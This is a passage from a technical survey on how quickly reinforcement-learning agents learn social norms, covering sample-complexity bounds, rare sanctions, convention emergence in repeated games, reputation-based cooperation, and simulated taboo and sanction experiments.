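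These figures include only the samples needed to identify the norm. The agent must also know how to get around the room, which Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian learners know from the start.

The calculation also depends on three assumptions:

- **The true norm is on the list.** If it isn't, the learner may eliminate every candidate, or settle on one that happens to fit so far. It can instead look for the candidate with the fewest errors, but this takes more data. Estimating the error rates of all 50 candidates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 1,521 examples by a standard bound.
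- **The feedback is free of noise.** If one reaction in 20 is wrong, the six-step search eliminates the true norm with a probability of about 26%. Over 139 examples, the true norm has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving. A learner can cope with noise by lowering a norm's probability after a conflicting observation instead of deleting it, but it then needs more observations.
- **The examples are independent.** Consecutive steps in a queue are nearly the same example, so 139 steps could contain the information of only a few. The examples must also come from the situations in which the agent will later act. A newcomer that always uses the same door can't distinguish two norms that differ only at the other one.

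### When sanctions are rare

If bystanders punish each violation independently with probability *p*, the first sanction comes on violation number *k* with probability (1 − *p*)^(*k*−1) · *p*, and on average it comes on violation number 1/*p*. The wait can be much longer with bad luck. A 95% chance of at least one sanction requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) violations, rounded up.

| Chance that a violation is punished | Average violations until the first sanction | Violations for a 95% chance of a sanction |
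|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 11 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

These are counts of violations, and the agent may need many more steps or episodes to commit that many. If it commits the forbidden act in one episode out of ten and bystanders punish 5% of violations, the first punishment takes 200 episodes on average.

Rare enforcement also makes going unpunished much less informative. When punishment is certain, one unpunished act proves that the act is permitted. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the agent would have to repeat the act 59 times without a reaction to be similarly confident. A search through 50 candidate norms could then take 354 actions instead of six.

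An agent won't learn to follow a norm, however much experience it has, if the average penalty for violating the norm is smaller than the gain. With the café's values, this happens whenever *p* is below one half. With more samples, the agent then correctly learns that jumping the queue earns more reward than waiting.

Monitored decision processes, in which the agent does not always see its reward, are the closest formal setting to norm learning. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a bound on the number of samples that grows with 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of seeing the reward. In its experiments, the proposed algorithm still learned when ρ was as low as 5%. In *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a hidden reward arrives as a special "unobservable" symbol, so the agent knows when it has missed a reward. A newcomer who breaks a norm and goes unpunished gets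 no such signal, because a permitted act also brings no penalty.

### When several agents learn at once

The bounds so far treat everyone except the learner as part of its environment. This suits the café, where the other customers follow fixed scripts. Their positions add to the number of states, but the newcomer still has only five actions. When several agents learn together, the result of each step depends on all their actions. Eight agents with five actions each have 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions in every state.

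The direct approach is to sample every joint action in every state and compute an equilibrium, meaning a set of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of samples this approach needs. The bound is proportional to the number of joint actions, so adding a ninth agent with five actions would multiply it by five.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this growth by having each agent estimate the value of each state rather than of each joint action. Each agent chooses actions with a method that makes no assumption about how payoffs change over time, and it does not need to see what the others do. The number of episodes needed is on the order of H⁵SA/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode and A is the largest number of actions available to any agent, which is 5 for the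 eight agents. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) obtains a bound of the same order. The sample requirement of Q-FTRL, an algorithm that Chen and colleagues describe, depends less heavily on episode length but grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 40 here.

With so few samples, the agents usually learn an equilibrium weaker than a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently and none can gain by changing only its own policy. Jin and colleagues guarantee this for two agents with exactly opposed interests. Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally intractable for games in general, so for larger groups they guarantee a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each agent receives an instruction from a shared random signal and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. An agent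 might still gain by disobeying after seeing its instruction. A correlated equilibrium rules this out too, but the bound then grows with A² instead of A.

None of these guarantees determines which equilibrium the agents will reach. For example, queueing could be one equilibrium and pushing in another. A newcomer has to learn the one its community already follows, which may be easier. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that the exponential growth in samples applies to finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch, and that data from agents who already play one provide additional information.

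The guarantee for V-learning also requires every agent to run the algorithm, and it covers the agents' final policies rather than their losses during training, which for a norm learner include sanctions. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee that even two agents, each acting independently based on the current state, will both have an average regret that shrinks to zero. This result applies to the policies V-learning uses during training.

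An agent learns from how others behaved in the past, but their behaviour may have changed since. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) measures a learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best fixed policy it could have chosen in hindsight. If the opponents reveal their policies after each episode, and either the opponents' policies or the fixed policies used for comparison come from a small set, regret over K episodes grows as √K, so the average loss per episode falls tenfold with a hundred times as many episodes. If the opponents do not reveal their policies, learning can be intractable even when both sets are small. A newcomer faces this harder case because it sees its neighbours' actions but not their policies.

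These are worst-case results, and most communities do not try to confuse newcomers. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that a learner can achieve regret of order √T, where T is the length of play, when there are limits on how an opponent can respond to it. A community that reacts to similar conduct in similar ways is probably closer to this case than one that enforces its norms erratically.

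### A model of learning from what people reward

*Alignment by Socialization* (November 2026) applies this kind of mathematics to rules of conduct. It models a lineage, which is a population of copies of an agent. In each generation, all copies face the same situation, and each chooses between a task action, such as sharing a requested document, and a conduct action, such as withholding it. People then reward one of the two actions. Every copy that took the rewarded action produces the same number of new copies, and the others produce none.

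The model rests on three assumptions. Situations and rewards are independent from one generation to the next, with fixed probabilities that the agents cannot influence. The rewarded action is the same for every copy. The lineage is large enough that a 20% chance of taking an action means exactly 20% of the copies take it.

Under these assumptions, a lineage grows fastest if its copies take each action as often as people reward it. Suppose people reward the task action 80% of the time and the conduct action the other 20%. A single copy would do best by always taking the task action, but if every copy did so, the lineage would die out the first time people rewarded the conduct action. Splitting the copies 80 to 20 avoids this, although the average copy then earns a reward only 68% of the time. This result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy were judged separately, always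 taking the more frequently rewarded action would be best for the lineage too. A lone newcomer that wants to avoid sanctions therefore has no reason to match frequencies this way.

The learned policy keeps two counts for each situation: *n*, the number of times it has occurred, and *k*, the number of times people rewarded the task action. The share of copies that take the task action is

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

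where α and β represent the agent's initial disposition. If both are 1, half the copies take the task action in a situation that the lineage has never met. After ten occurrences in which people never rewarded it, the share is 1/12, or about 8%.

As experience accumulates, f converges to the true frequency of reward in every situation. The paper measures the shortfall as growth regret, the difference between the lineage's growth rate and the best possible one. After *t* generations, its expected value is approximately

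c / t, with c = ½ · (number of situations where people reward each action sometimes) + α · (number where they never reward the task action) + β · (number where they always do)

The numerical example has 144 equally likely situations. In 84 of them people sometimes reward each action, and in the other 60 they never reward the task action, so with α = β = 1, c is 42 + 60 = 102. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 occurrences of each situation, the regret is about 0.005. The best policy that gives the two objectives fixed weights has a regret of 0.074, which more experience doesn't reduce. As in the bound for a table, the experience needed grows with the number of distinct situations, because the agent learns each one separately.

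The learned policy never completely stops taking the task action, even in situations where people never reward it. If an evaluator checks one random copy each time such a situation occurs, the expected number of violations is about 6.5 over the first 1,000 occurrences and 13.4 over the first million.

The model leaves out much of what makes norms slow to learn from scratch. After every choice, its agent finds out which action people would have rewarded, even if it took a different one, so it does not need to explore or wait for a rare sanction. Each choice is also a single step, so the agent does not have to work out which of several actions led to a reward. The c/t rate is therefore better read as what an agent can achieve with complete feedback. The policy also converges to what people actually reward, so if they reward a harmful shortcut a fifth of the time, it will converge to taking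 that shortcut a fifth of the time.

In a new situation, an agent that keeps separate counts for each situation acts on its initial disposition, however much it has learned elsewhere. The paper also considers an agent that averages over situations it regards as similar. This agent's willingness to take the task action can't exceed the larger of its initial disposition and the highest reward frequency it has seen, even if the task becomes far more valuable than before. But this limit offers little protection if the agent mistakes a situation with a strict prohibition for one in which people nearly always reward the task.

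When the environment changes, past experience slows learning. Suppose people have rewarded only the conduct action in 1,000 occurrences of a situation, and the lineage then moves to a test environment that rewards only the task action. If α and β are equal, half the copies choose the task action only after 1,000 more occurrences. But an evaluator who checks one copy each time is more likely than not to see a violation within 37 occurrences, and this wait grows only with the square root of the number of earlier occurrences.

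By the same arithmetic, an agent that has met a situation 1,000 times where the norm is absent must meet it about 1,000 more times among people who enforce the norm before at least half its copies comply. An agent that gives more weight to recent events adapts faster. If each new observation moves f a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome, the agent's disposition reverses within seven occurrences, however long its previous experience. But such an agent loses a well-learned norm just as quickly, and where people sometimes reward each action, its behaviour keeps fluctuating.

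## Populations that settle conventions in repeated games

When several agents learn at once, the mathematical guarantees do not determine which equilibrium they will reach. Researchers have studied this by simulating populations. In the simplest design, agents meet in random pairs, play a small game and adjust their behaviour according to their own payoffs. The population starts without a norm, and researchers measure how long the agents take to agree on one.

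### Choosing a side of the road

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, studied a game in which two agents each choose one of two actions and gain only if they choose the same one. Sen and Airiau (2007), in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, had each agent learn by playing such games with many different partners. The games were private: an agent saw only its own, and it couldn't recognise the agents it met, so it had to learn one way of playing against everybody. A follow-up by Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2007), *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, uses these payoffs for two drivers who meet on a road:

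| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps left** | 4 for each | −1 for each |
| **Keeps right** | −1 for each | 4 for each |

Both sides of the road work equally well. The researchers call the outcome a norm, although without sanctions it is closer to a convention.

Suppose four agents learn by Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1. Every Q-value starts at 0 and, for simplicity, the agents consider only the immediate payoff.

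| Round | Who meets | Choices | Payoff for each | New entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | left, right | −1 | A's left −0.1, B's right −0.1 |
| 2 | A and C | right, right | 4 | right 0.4 for both |
| 2 | B and D | left, left | 4 | left 0.4 for both |
| 3 | A and B | right, left | −1 | A's right 0.26, B's left 0.26 |

After round 3, A still prefers the right and B the left. A would need four more collisions in a row before it switched. If its entry for the right were 4, A would need 17.

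The larger group eventually wins because its members collide less often. If a share *p* of the population keeps left, keeping left earns 5*p* − 1 on average and keeping right earns 4 − 5*p*. When 52% keep left, keeping left earns only 0.2 points more per meeting, a difference that chance in who meets whom can easily hide. At 90%, it earns 4 points more. Agreement therefore tends to come slowly at first and then quickly.

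### How long agreement takes

Shoham and Tennenholtz used a coupon-collector argument to derive a lower bound that applies to any learning rule. An agent can't learn from meetings it hasn't had, so if half of 225 agents start on the losing side, each agent in that half must play at least once before it has any reason to switch. With random pairs, the last of them plays its first game after about 600 meetings on average.

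Actual learners take much longer. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, compared learning rules in populations of 225 agents:

- **Q-learning**, with random exploration 10% of the time, took about 100 iterations.
- **WoLF-PHC** ("win or learn fast"), which gradually shifts the probability of each action and does so faster when the agent is doing badly, took about 1,000.
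- **Fictitious play**, in which an agent tracks how often others have chosen each action and plays the best response, took about 50,000.

In the 2007 version of the design, each agent starts one game and updates its learning once per iteration, so the Q-learners needed about 100 updates each, or 22,500 games in total. This is very little experience for reinforcement learning, but each agent has only four values to learn, one for each of two actions in each of two roles. The roles are meeting a car on the agent's left and meeting one on its right.

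The researchers counted a norm as established when the average payoff reached 3.5, which requires 90% of meetings to end in a match. If all the Q-learners prefer the same side but explore 10% of the time, their average payoff is about 3.53. When everyone meets everyone, a single dissenter among the 225 would lower it to about 3.49, just below the threshold. Adoption thresholds such as the 90% used by Woodgate and colleagues allow far more dissent in a population of this size.

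The time agents take to settle on a convention also depends on their starting probabilities. In *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms*, Brooks, Iba and Sen (2011) gave each agent a single number, its probability of keeping right. After two agents meet, each changes the probability of the action it just took by a fixed amount, raising it if they matched and lowering it if they collided. Brooks and colleagues proved that all the agents end up on the same side, and wrote an equation for the average time this takes. For 100 agents and changes of 0.01, it gives about 13,000 meetings, or 260 per agent, if every agent starts at 0.5, but only about 4,000 meetings if they all start at 0.6. Most of the time from a 0.5 start therefore goes into breaking the tie. Agents that begin with opposite leanings take considerably longer than agents that all begin undecided, even when the average probability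 is the same.

A few agents that never change their choice can help a population settle on a convention sooner. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced some WoLF-PHC learners with agents that always kept right. One such agent made no difference, two or three gave a modest speed-up, and four, less than 2% of the population, gave a clearer one. When they placed one agent that always kept left and one that always kept right in the same population, the learners still converged on a single side, and they settled on left and right about equally often.

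Mixed populations that combined Q-learners with either of the slower types settled within about 500 iterations, and a mixture of WoLF-PHC and fictitious play took about 2,000. Fictitious play alone took 25 times as long as this last mixture, so the slowest learners evidently settle much sooner alongside faster ones.

### Meeting only the neighbours

In both papers by Mukherjee and colleagues, the agents have fixed places on a 15-by-15 grid and meet only agents within a distance D. Any two agents can meet when D is 15, as in Sen and Airiau's original experiments, while each agent has four neighbours when D is 1.

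On the grid, the populations with four neighbours per agent settled fastest. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to repetition. An agent meets the same few neighbours often, so each has more influence on it, and it has fewer different behaviours to adjust to. Small neighbourhoods could instead have slowed agreement, because different parts of the grid could settle on different sides and then have to resolve the conflict. Sen and Airiau had already found that two groups which rarely interact can develop different norms.

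Part of the advantage may come from using average payoff as the measure. If half the agents keep left and half keep right, and everyone can meet everyone, the average payoff is 1.5. If the two halves occupy separate bands of the grid and meet only their immediate neighbours, most meetings succeed and the average is about 3.26, with the exploration rate used for Q-learners. The payoff curve can therefore rise steeply while the population remains split. This doesn't explain the whole effect. A population split this way still falls short of the 3.5 threshold, and snapshots of individual agents in one run show that many more had settled by iteration 480 with D at 1 than with D at 15.

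The same snapshots allow a rough estimate of how many collisions happened during learning. At iteration 145, the WoLF-PHC agents were still exploring and receiving little reward. If half of their games up to then ended in a mismatch, the population had about 16,000 collisions before either side took a clear lead.

### Helping according to reputation

Players in the donation game have conflicting interests, unlike drivers choosing a side of the road. A donor can incur a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*, but in any single game the donor does better by refusing. One possible remedy is indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have a good reputation, including strangers. The norm is then the rule observers use to judge donors. It is closer to a full social norm than keeping left is, because agents can withhold help from somebody who never wronged them.

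*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) compares five such rules in a population of 500 Q-learners. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent knows both players' reputations when it chooses to cooperate or defect. A central system then updates the reputations.

| Assessment norm | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Outcome |
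|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | cooperation |
| Image Score | good | bad | good | bad | defection |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | defection |
| All Bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | defection |

The two successful norms are the only ones that let an agent refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation without losing its own good one. Under Image Score and Shunning, an agent that punishes a defector this way damages its own reputation, so others then refuse to help it.

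The learning curves cover about 800 episodes. At first, discriminators, which cooperate selectively based on reputation, compete with agents that always defect. Once there are enough discriminators, the population shifts rapidly towards cooperation. This takes fewer discriminators under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. The paper doesn't give the number of games per episode, so the 800 episodes can't be converted into experience per agent or compared with the driving results.

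In Smit and Santos's *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), 50 Q-learners play 250,000 donation games, which is 10,000 per agent, half of them as donor on average. These figures cover the whole simulation, so cooperation may have appeared much earlier. Stern Judging again supports high cooperation, in a population divided into groups of 45 and 5.

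The agents' update rule explains why they take longer to learn a reputation norm than which side of the road to use. Helping immediately lowers the donor's estimated value of helping. With a cost of 1 and a learning factor of 0.1, that value falls from 0 to −0.1. When another agent later gives the donor a benefit of 10, the donor credits it to its most recent action in the same kind of situation. If that action was helping, the value of helping rises to 0.91, but if it was refusing, the value of refusing rises instead. Only the norm connects good conduct with later help, and the agents discover this connection through many such noisy updates.

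### Benefits, costs and the order of updates

The ratio of benefit to cost determines whether this connection is worth learning. Suppose that helping now earns a good name, which brings help one step later. Helping then costs *c* and, after discounting, returns γ*b*, so it pays if

γ > c / b

The agent has to value the next step at more than half of the present one when the ratio is 2, but only at more than an eighth when the ratio is 8. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports the same condition for eight cooperative strategies, each paired with a suitable norm, when agents can almost always see each other's reputations.

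This condition concerns whether cooperation lasts once it exists, but agents that learn from scratch may never start cooperating. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) describes earlier work in which populations of reinforcement learners failed to cooperate even with a centralised reputation scheme that should have made cooperation stable. Chiva Gil finds reputation considerably more effective and argues that the choice of learning algorithm and the information in the state explain much of the difference. The agents have to learn the long-term value of a good reputation before defectors take over.

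To test this, Chiva Gil ran four algorithms under Stern Judging at benefit-to-cost ratios from 2 to 8. Q-learning and the closely related SARSA update online, after each experience, while the other two collect a batch of experiences first. When a batch contains repeated experiences of the same action in the same situation, one of these two averages them and updates once, and the other applies the updates in sequence. If an entry starts at 0 and the learning factor is 0.1, ten payoffs of 1 raise the entry to 0.1 with averaging and to about 0.65 with sequential updates. So agents that update sequentially learn fastest about the situations they meet most often. Chiva Gil found that this property, and randomness in the updates, helped populations reach the tipping point. A study that reports only "Q-learning" therefore omits how the updates are applied, which can determine whether cooperation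 appears.

### An agent that chooses the norm

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) study a reinforcement learning agent that chooses norms for others instead of following one. At each step it picks one of 16 assessment norms for a population of 100 other agents, and its reward is the resulting level of cooperation. Each of these agents always helps, always refuses or helps only those judged good. At most one of them changes strategy per step, mainly by imitating a more successful agent. The learning agent can't see these strategies, only a sample of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 interactions before each choice.

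In preliminary results after 2 million training steps, agents that saw larger samples of interactions generally achieved more cooperation, though not every increase in sample size helped. An agent that saw a single interaction did about as well as choosing norms at random. Even with 1,000 interactions, the learned policies did worse than keeping a good norm such as Stern Judging throughout.

Learning is difficult partly because some observations provide little information. Unconditional helpers and discriminators both help good recipients, so the agent can distinguish them only by how they treat bad ones. If 2% of recipients are bad, a sample of 100 contains about two useful cases. The population can also remain near universal refusal for long periods, which gives the agent thousands of nearly identical experiences. Training on several populations in parallel helped with this. The comparison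 also gives agents the same number of steps but different numbers of observations. Over all of training, the agent with the largest samples saw 2 billion interactions and the one with the smallest saw 2 million.

### What a newcomer would face

The convergence times in these games mostly measure how long agents take to adjust to each other. A newcomer that joined the drivers after they had all settled on the right would learn much faster. If it tried the left first, one collision would lower its Q-value for the left to −0.1. It would then try the right, earn 4 and stay there. Unless a neighbour explored at random, it would need two meetings, or four if it had to learn both roles separately, whereas each Q-learner in the founding population needed about 100 updates.

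These conventions are easy to learn because there is little to find. A driver has two options and gets a clear payoff from every meeting, and an agent in the reputation games receives "good" or "bad" as a ready-made label. Unlike these agents, the newcomer in the café has to notice a queue, walk to the back of it and work out which of the last 20 moves caused a penalty. The other customers also already follow the norm and will not adjust it for the newcomer. The figure of 100 updates is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on the newcomer's learning time.

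## Populations that learn to punish and comply in simulated worlds

The drivers and donors in repeated games choose between two ready-made actions. In the early 2020s, researchers at the AI company DeepMind put populations of agents into small two-dimensional worlds, where the agents also had to learn to walk, find food and aim a punishment. No agent enforces a norm at the start, so the population has to learn both to punish violations and to avoid them, and the time it needs depends on both.

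### A poisonous berry and a taboo

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the berry-foraging game. Each population has 12 agents with separate networks, and 8 of them forage in each episode of 1,000 steps, on a map of 33 by 12 cells. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself, in which every berry and every other agent is a single coloured pixel. Its network therefore receives 675 numbers per step, not many more than the café networks receive. The agents start with random weights and no concept of a norm or a punishment. They can only make basic moves, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam.

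Berries come in 24 colours, and eating one earns 4 points. They regrow fast enough that the agents don't compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each further berry earns it 1 point instead of 4. If an agent eats a berry every ten steps and the poison lasts until the episode ends, a pink berry eaten at step 100 earns the agent 4 points but reduces its later earnings by 240. By the time the loss begins, the agent has eaten about ten other berries, any of which could seem to be the cause.

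The agents learned from segments of 100 steps, which probably made the connection even harder to find. A segment containing the pink berry ended before the poison took effect, so the agent could learn of the harm only indirectly, through its estimate of the reward still to come after the segment.

The beam lets agents punish each other. Firing it at another agent costs the user 20 points and the target 35. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions:

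- With no taboo, punishing never pays.
- With a useful taboo, an agent that eats a pink berry changes colour in the eyes of the others. Whoever hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.
- With a useful and an arbitrary taboo, eating one particular harmless berry also marks the eater.

The eater can't see its own mark, so it finds out about the taboo only when another agent punishes it.

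Under these payoffs, a taboo berry earns 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so an agent does better to avoid the berry once the others punish more than about 11% of violations, even ignoring the poison. An agent gains from punishing only if more than 57% of its hits land on marked agents. Every punishment lowers the group's total score, by 20 points if the target was marked and 55 if it wasn't, but one that prevents a poisoning makes up for the loss within seven berries.

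### The order of learning

Training lasted about a billion steps per agent, or a million episodes. At one step per second, that would be 32 years of foraging, and it is a thousand times as long as the café networks trained for one norm. The researchers trained 15 populations in each of the two taboo conditions and 5 without a taboo. They report returns and violations as curves, which show roughly these stages in the populations with taboos:

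| Stage | What the agents learn | Taboo berries eaten | Group's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | To stop hitting unmarked agents | Many, and more with two taboos than with one | Rises quickly |
| Early | To hit marked agents | Many, until punishment becomes effective | Bears the growing cost of punishment |
| Middle | To avoid taboo berries | Fall, and faster with two taboos | Highest with two taboos, lowest with none |
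| Late | To keep avoiding them | Fewer with two taboos than with one | No significant difference between one taboo and two |

Agents stop punishing the innocent fastest in the condition without a taboo, where no hit ever earns anything.

Punishing a violator is harder because the agent has to recognise the changed colour, chase the violator and fire in the right direction. The 15 points it gains are worth slightly less than four berries, so a chase that takes longer than gathering four berries earns less than gathering would. As agents get better at punishing, the number of successful punishments rises sharply.

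Agents can learn which berries to avoid only after the population has learned to punish violators quickly. A marked agent stays marked until another agent hits it, so in a population of poor enforcers the punishment may come as late as the poison. When enforcement becomes quick, agents start to eat fewer taboo berries, and punishments also fall because there are fewer violators. In the populations without a taboo, the share of time that agents spent poisoned did not fall during training.

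The curves don't show whether agents spend less time marked because they break fewer taboos or because others punish them sooner, which removes the mark. To find out, Köster and colleagues took copies of each agent from 20 points in training and put each copy in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. With learning switched off, they measured how long the copy took to eat the berry or hit the marked agent, up to 30 steps. Agents from both taboo conditions learned to avoid the pink berry, while agents from populations without a taboo did not. Since nobody in the room could punish them for eating it, this suggests that they had learned to avoid the berry itself rather than to check whether anyone was watching.

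### What the arbitrary taboo adds

An agent that has learned to chase and hit a marked neighbour can enforce any taboo, but it has to learn separately which berries to avoid. The arbitrary taboo therefore gives agents more practice at enforcing the useful one. If all 24 berry colours are equally common and untrained agents eat whatever they find, one berry in 24 marks its eater under a single taboo and one in 12 under two, so violators to practise on appear about twice as often.

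The extra practice raised returns in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten equal periods and compared the group's return with one taboo and with two. Two taboos gave significantly higher returns only in the fourth period (p = 0.0005), the fifth (p = 0.003) and the sixth (p = 0.022). Only the fourth and fifth periods, from about 300 to 500 million steps, meet the stricter threshold of 0.005 needed for ten comparisons. The second taboo therefore seems to speed up learning without raising the return that populations eventually reach.

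The arbitrary taboo also has drawbacks. Early in training, agents with two taboos commit more violations and receive more punishments. Each punishment for eating the harmless berry takes 20 points from the group and prevents no poisoning. Agents also permanently stop eating an edible berry, although this matters little when there are so many others. These losses may explain why agents with two taboos eventually avoid the poison better without earning significantly more.

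The experimenters assigned the taboos, so the comparison is good evidence that the second taboo caused the improvement. The evidence that it helped by giving agents practice at punishing is weaker. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent less time poisoned in the next 200 million, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos, the correlation was −0.39 and not statistically significant. The tests in empty rooms gave −0.86 and −0.46, and again only the one-taboo result was significant. Even the significant correlations could arise because agents in some populations happened to learn everything faster, including how to punish and how to avoid poison. A stronger test would start with agents that already punish well and check whether the second taboo still helps.

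Köster and colleagues' 2020 preprint of the study describes the same game and reports the same test statistics. It places the benefit in the third to fifth periods instead of the fourth to sixth, probably because its numbering starts at zero. It also includes experiments that vary the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay of the poison, and it describes relapses into punishing unmarked agents. The tests in empty rooms appear only in the 2022 paper. Both report the same main result from the same comparison, so they don't count as two independent confirmations.

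### An agent that learns what its group punishes

In the berry game, the rules of the simulation specify which acts are violations. In Vinitsky and colleagues' worlds, no act is a violation until agents start punishing it, so the population also has to settle on what the norm forbids.

The Classifier Norm Model agent combines a record of everybody's sanctions, a neural network that predicts what the group would punish, and a motive to punish in line with that prediction.

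The record consists of sanctioning opportunities, which arise whenever an agent is able to fire its beam and has another agent in range. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives the full record, including events it didn't witness. In a game with 16 agents, that can be up to 1,600 events in 100 steps, whereas an agent can make at most 100 such decisions itself.

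Each agent makes this prediction with its own classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, which it trains on the public record. The classifier takes the image that the potential punisher saw just before deciding whether to punish, and outputs Ψ, the estimated probability that the group would disapprove.

The motive is an extra term in the agent's reward:

- +α if the agent punishes and Ψ is at least 0.5
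- −β if the agent punishes and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent does not punish

In the main experiments, β is twice α, so punishing earns internal reward on average only if it agrees with the classifier more than two-thirds of the time. The agent gets no internal reward for complying, but it learns to comply because the others hit it when it doesn't. The first hit freezes it for 25 steps and leaves a temporary mark. If it is hit again before the mark fades, it loses 10 points and disappears from the game for another 25 steps.

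### The bandwagon effect

This design turns small chance differences in punishment into norms. In one of the two test worlds, agents plant berries, and each agent's colour shows what it planted last. Agents that have recently only eaten tend to be grey. Suppose half the agents are grey and, by chance, untrained agents hit grey ones at 6% of opportunities and coloured ones at 4%. Training gives the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, so the ideal classifier would output about 0.55 for a grey agent and 0.44 for a coloured one. These outputs fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so every agent now gains by hitting grey agents and loses by hitting coloured ones. The gap in punishment rates then grows, which gives grey agents a reason to start planting.

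Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and it doesn't necessarily lead to the best norm. In the planting game, 16 agents can plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other, so no agent prefers blue.

| Berries planted | Relative growth | Average points per berry | Relative income |
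|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all three | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Only red, or only green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Only blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |

These figures follow from the game's rules if agents eat every berry as it grows and lose nothing by planting or punishing. A population that agrees on blue earns a third less than one that agrees on red, but more than twice as much as one that never agrees. In the experiments, some populations settled on blue, and returns varied widely between runs.

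Over 20 runs, the most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average, and returns were higher than for agents without the classifier and the motive. In the other test world, agents have to clean a river and agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove. Returns were also higher there, over ten runs. The improvement came from a change in who got hit, since the number of hits stayed about the same in the planting game and rose in the cleaning game. Agents learn to plant when most of the hits fall on free-riders, but they can't learn what to do differently from the same number of hits if planters and free-riders are hit equally often.

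In runs of up to about 500 million steps, most of the change in planting behaviour came in the first 100 million. After that, one population fell back into free-riding and a few others shifted slightly. One hundred million steps is a tenth of the training time in the poisonous-berry study, but the games and tasks differ too much to conclude that agents with this design learn norms ten times faster.

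The researchers also tested changes to the agent in the cleaning game. In the main experiments, the classifier stops learning after 50 or 100 million steps (the main text and the appendix are inconsistent about the planting game). When they let it keep learning, returns rose early and then fell, probably because once a behaviour disappears, the classifier gets no more examples of it being punished and stops classifying it as wrong. Agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves did better than the baseline, but not as well as those with the public record.

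### How much of this is prior knowledge

The Classifier Norm Model learns from scratch in the sense that it starts with random weights and no information about which acts its group will punish. But much of the general structure of norms is built in. The model is designed to divide behaviour into approved and disapproved, to recognise which events are sanctions, and to punish what others punish. A plain Q-learner has none of these features and would have to learn from its own losses alone.

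The agents learn partly with help from the design of the game. The classifier sees only a single image, which is enough because the game displays each agent's recent conduct as a colour. It could not learn a norm about something that leaves no visible trace. In an earlier version of the planting game, agents learned to keep recolouring berries quickly so that others wouldn't mistake them for free-riders. The researchers then changed the rules so that agents turn grey less often once one colour dominates. They also chose when to freeze the classifier by watching how its accuracy developed in a run without freezing. An agent in an unfamiliar community would not have this information, and if the community later changed its norm, a frozen classifier would keep predicting the old one.

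The poisonous-berry agents are simpler but get even more help from their environment. The simulation detects every violation, marks the violator and gives 35 points to whoever punishes it. Köster and colleagues say they have not shown that punishment would arise without this reward. Their billion steps measure how long agents take to learn to punish and comply when punishing is already rewarded.

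A more recent experiment suggests that extra reward terms can contribute a lot. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, a reinforcement learning agent with extra reward for predictable outcomes, aligned values and awareness of who has the advantage did about as well in a pedestrian-vehicle game as a language model following the same principles, while an agent trained on the task reward alone did not. These terms describe good coordination directly, so they supply much more of the norm's content than an instruction to punish whatever the group punishes. Comparisons of learning speed seem fairer if they treat all such agents as having had help and report what kind.

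### Sanctions, messages and hints

People often express disapproval without imposing a penalty, and this may also affect how quickly a norm spreads. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) studied this in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents use Q-learning to choose between staying at home and visiting a park, a café or a vaccination clinic. The norm that infected agents must keep out of public places is built into the simulation, so the agents have to learn to follow it but don't have to invent it.

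The study compares five societies:

- In the Primitive society, agents do not react to each other's conduct.
- In the Penalty society, they can force a violator into quarantine, which costs it 1 point.
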